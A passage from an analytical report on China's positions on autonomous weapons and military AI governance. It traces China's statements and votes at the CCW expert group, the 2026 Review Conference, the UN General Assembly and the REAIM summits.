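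China did not say in October 2025 how detailed the agreement on scope would have to be, or whether negotiations must wait until Russia and the United States are willing to negotiate. If negotiations must wait for them, those two governments can decide when conditions are mature, and China can keep supporting a treaty without having to negotiate one. China's support would be easier to judge if it named the points on which states still have to agree.

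### The expert group's final sessions

Many other governments concluded in 2025 and 2026 that it was time to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had grown to 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the membership. Some had not yet explicitly supported a legal instrument, so the figure measures readiness to negotiate on the draft more than commitment to a particular result.

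China does not appear to have been prominent in the formal debates. Automated Decision Research named five countries that spoke ten times or more at the March 2026 session, led by Russia and Austria, and another twenty that spoke at least five times. China was in neither group. But a delegation can influence a text without speaking often, particularly in informal consultations, and no readily available record shows what China sought in the drafting.

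China's statements are on record from the following week, when CCW parties met to prepare the Review Conference. On 7 September, China said it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The next day it welcomed the expert group's report and said it expected the Review Conference to agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage.

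China's support for new rules put it closer to Austria than to Russia, but China did not join the calls for negotiations. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would settle nothing. Sri Lanka also asked for an explicit negotiating mandate, and New Zealand said it was time to move to negotiations. China's wording on the mandate was closer to Russia's. Russia wanted a mandate "acceptable to all", but it also said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion, which China did not say.

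### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the week, drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations throughout. Delegations talked informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

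Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. In the final hours, some of the strongest supporters, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

After four in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, with the expert group reporting back in 2028. They left its legal form open, so it could still become a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which covered only elements of an instrument. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

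No record of what China said at the conference is readily available. The Reuters and AFP reports do not mention China's statements, and the two EU diplomats did not name China among the states that resisted binding rules. This does not show that China supported such rules, since the diplomats may have named only the most vocal opponents. China did not block the decision, and the outcome is compatible with its September request for a mandate within the CCW that everyone could accept.

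Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument midway through the conference, but it is unconfirmed whether China was one of them. Whether China is counted depends on the criterion, as it did in earlier lists. In 2018 the campaign listed China among 26 countries that wanted a ban and among 32 that wanted to negotiate new law, noting both times that China would ban only use. Human Rights Watch, a member of the campaign, later included China among 30 countries calling for a ban, and noted that China had called for a treaty on use. Based on its October 2025 statement, China could be counted among states that support a treaty in principle, but not among those that want to start negotiating one now.

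## China's General Assembly votes and its part in the REAIM summits

China says the UN should lead in governing military AI and that every country should have a say in the rules. Its record only partly matches this position. In November 2025 it abstained on every disputed paragraph of a General Assembly text on autonomous weapons, but on the same day it voted for every disputed paragraph of a text on military AI in general. Outside the UN, it endorsed the outcome of the first REAIM summit but not those of the next two.

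### China's case for the UN

China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW Review Conference in December 2021. It urged countries, particularly major powers, not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. It wanted a broadly supported international framework open to all countries, and help for developing countries. It also warned against drawing ideological lines and putting up barriers to technology in the name of national security.

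Chinese officials still make much the same argument. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, gave the First Committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), Sun also supported a UN role in developing international frameworks.

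On 24 November 2026, three days after the Review Conference ended, China's UN ambassador Fu Cong spoke in a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported that Fu called for support for the UN as the main channel for global technology governance. He also defended the right of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes, and criticised "overstretching the concept of national security" and "inciting bloc confrontation".

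China often uses such language about American export controls, including those on advanced chips. Its case for the UN is therefore partly about access to technology. Sun also announced that China would again submit its own General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses. The case can still be sincere. Countries that cannot build autonomous weapons may have to face them, and they have good reason to distrust rules that only the producers have written.

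But "the UN" covers bodies with different rules. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, while China has a veto in the Security Council. Sun also wanted to strengthen the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has only 65 members and works by consensus. The CCW, which China considers the best forum for autonomous weapons, is a separate treaty that about a third of UN members have not joined. If the main concern were to give every state a say, the General Assembly would be the obvious choice.

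### The resolutions on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has returned to the subject every year since.

| Resolution | Main request | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| 79/62 (2024) | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 166–3–15 | Not confirmed |
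| 80/57 (2025) | CCW parties should complete the elements of an instrument | 164–6–7 | Abstained |

A fourth text won 163 votes in the First Committee in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2024 and 2026 totals do not show how China voted, so it may not have abstained every year.

The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the official record of the debate, shows that governments already disagreed over the forum before the first vote. Russia said the text was meant to undermine the Geneva expert group and move the subject to the UN. The United States also defended the CCW and opposed any parallel process, but it voted for the resolution because it thought the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group. Since a government could prefer the CCW and still vote in favour, China's preference for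 the CCW does not by itself explain its abstention.

The 2024 resolution went further by creating what Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) called a new forum under UN auspices. China took part in the consultations, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists it among the speakers on 12 May 2025. Russia later dismissed the consultations as a limited number of states repeating well-known positions.

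China abstained on the 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2025), although it should have been easier for China to accept because it created no new forum. The Assembly stressed the need to address these weapons in the context of the CCW and asked the convention's parties to work towards completing the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the text "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not call for urgent negotiations on a treaty. Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey also abstained, while Russia and the United States were among the six states that voted against.

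### Eleven abstentions

The First Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 text before voting on the whole. China abstained on all eleven, as did Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, according to the United Nations roll call.

China had an obvious reason to withhold support from two of them. One noted the Secretary-General's calls for states to start negotiating a treaty. The other was the request to finish the elements with a view to negotiations, which went beyond China's support for a treaty "when the conditions are mature". India, Japan and South Korea abstained on that request too.

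It is less clear what China disliked in some of the other paragraphs. One expressed concern about an arms race, which China itself warns against. Another affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and a third recognised the contributions of UN bodies, the Red Cross and researchers. There was no separate vote on the paragraphs that welcomed the expert group's work and stressed the CCW, so the roll call does not show whether China would have supported them.

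Other governments varied their votes by paragraph. India voted for eight of the eleven paragraphs and abstained on three. The United States voted for seven and against four, including the paragraph that welcomed the New York consultations. Their votes show which passages they disliked. China's abstention on every paragraph suggests that it objected to the exercise as a whole, or that its delegation had instructions to stay neutral throughout.

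Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the states that explained their votes on this text, but the wording of China's explanation is not readily available. The closest statement of its views is a speech that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the previous month, in which the Chinese delegation supported the CCW as the most appropriate forum.

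### Why China voted differently on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which began the REAIM summits, also sponsor a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. The 2025 version set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The First Committee voted separately on fourteen of the resolution's paragraphs, and China voted for all fourteen.

In the final vote, the Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China almost certainly voted in favour, since it was not among the states that opposed the resolution or abstained.

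Several paragraphs in the two texts covered similar ground:

| Subject of the paragraph | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Assembly resolutions | Abstained | For |
| International law, including human rights law | Abstained | For |
| Further exchanges among states | Abstained | For |

The mention of human rights law cannot by itself explain why China abstained on the autonomous-weapons text, since China accepted such language in the other text. China also does not oppose every discussion that the General Assembly sets up by majority vote.

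The difference between the texts could matter to China because states already had a forum for autonomous weapons, the CCW, but none devoted to military AI as a whole. A government that wanted to protect the CCW could therefore support talks on military AI and still be wary of a second set of talks on autonomous weapons. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons deferred to the CCW, but it also encouraged further exchanges and kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the next year.

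The resolutions also differed in their intended outcomes. The one on autonomous weapons pointed toward negotiations. When the Netherlands introduced the one on military AI, it promised a gradual approach and said "we do not presume a fixed endpoint", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). China could support the military AI resolution without bringing a treaty any closer.

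Both explanations fit the 2025 votes. China's vote would help distinguish between them if the sponsors of the military AI resolution asked the Assembly to start negotiating rules. China would have little reason to abstain if it only wanted to protect the CCW, but good reason if it wanted to avoid early commitments.

### AI and nuclear weapons

In 2025 the Assembly also adopted a new resolution, led by Mexico, on AI in nuclear command and control systems. It demanded that states keep these systems under human control and oversight until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against.

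China did not vote against, unlike the other four permanent members of the Security Council. It may have voted in favour, abstained or not voted. Egypt complained afterwards that nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" on Mexico's efforts to find common ground, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript. Egypt named no country, so its remark does not show how China voted.

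China had less reason than the others to object to the principle, since Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the resolution also refers to the elimination of nuclear arsenals, and China could object to that while accepting the principle.

### The three REAIM summits

| Summit | What the text asked of states | Endorsements | China |
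|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Continue the dialogue and develop national frameworks for responsible use | About 60 | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Assess risks, review legality and keep humans suitably involved | About 60 | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Follow principles on human responsibility, command, testing and training | 35 | Did not endorse |

The Hague call to action was very general. It affirmed the importance of using military AI responsibly and invited governments to write their own national strategies. China and the United States both endorsed it. China did so even though the forum was outside the UN and had not invited Russia.

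The Seoul blueprint for action was more specific and also called for human control and involvement in actions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it. China sent a representative but did not endorse it, nor did about 30 other governments at the summit. In A Coruña, only 35 of about 85 participating countries endorsed the summit's text, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

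No detailed Chinese explanation of either refusal is readily available, so any account of the change is partly guesswork. China may have refused in Seoul because of the passage on nuclear weapons, but it probably didn't object to the principle itself, since it accepted a similar one with the United States two months later. It may have objected to accepting the principle in a text that other governments had drafted, or without a matching commitment from the United States.

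China may also have disliked how detailed the texts were becoming. It could endorse the Hague text without changing anything it did, but the later texts gave critics more specific standards to hold it to. Those texts were still voluntary and left governments to decide how to apply them.

A general objection to REAIM is a less convincing explanation. In November 2025, between the second and third summits, Russia told the First Committee that two paragraphs of the military AI resolution promoted REAIM, which it described as a non-inclusive format. It also called "responsible use" a Western approach. Russia abstained on the two REAIM paragraphs, but China voted for both, and for the paragraphs whose language on responsible use Russia had criticised. China was evidently willing to let the UN take note of the summits, even though it had declined to endorse the outcome of the most recent one.

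### Does China prefer the UN on principle?

China's speeches and its votes for the UN exchanges on military AI support this explanation. It would also account for China's refusals in Seoul and A Coruña, since a few host governments lead the drafting at REAIM without a mandate from the UN membership.

China's endorsement at The Hague is harder to reconcile with its preference for the UN. REAIM was outside the UN in both 2023 and 2024, and the first summit fell short of the inclusiveness China had called for in 2021 because it excluded Russia. China might have endorsed the text as a useful first step and expected the UN to take over later. If so, it can prefer the UN and still join other initiatives when the text suits it.

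China's 2025 abstention on autonomous weapons is harder to reconcile with its stated positions. The New York consultations had included states outside the CCW, many of them small or developing countries. China attended, but abstained on the paragraph welcoming those consultations and on the one encouraging further exchanges, although its speeches suggest it would support both. China can answer that inclusion must be balanced against expertise and the participation of the main military powers, which is the usual argument for the CCW. That position is reasonable, but it limits how far China can claim that every state should have an equal say.

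### Does China prefer forums where it can block a result?

China can block a text in the CCW in Geneva, but not in the General Assembly or at REAIM. This would explain why it favours the CCW for autonomous weapons, withholds support from the Assembly's resolutions on them, and refused to endorse the summit texts in Seoul and A Coruña.

China's votes on military AI are evidence against the idea that it mainly wanted a veto. Russia wanted to discuss the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus, and Belarus proposed both that body and the CCW. China could have joined them, but it voted for the new exchanges, which the General Assembly had created by majority vote and could later extend in the same way.

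China also welcomes majority votes when it likes the text. In 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52 to call for early work based on a draft treaty against weapons in outer space, which China and Russia had first presented in 2008. China spoke on the text in the First Committee and showed no reluctance to let a majority override so many objections. But the resolution left the negotiations to the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block them. China may not mind majority votes on recommendations as long as binding rules still need consensus.

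That narrower version is difficult to test in Geneva because other states have done the blocking. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the Review Conference's agreement of November 2026. China may value a veto that it has not had to use, or it may value the CCW mainly because its rivals are there. Observers could tell these motives apart if Russia and the United States agreed to a binding protocol that banned more weapons than China wanted, because China would then have to accept the protocol or block it openly.
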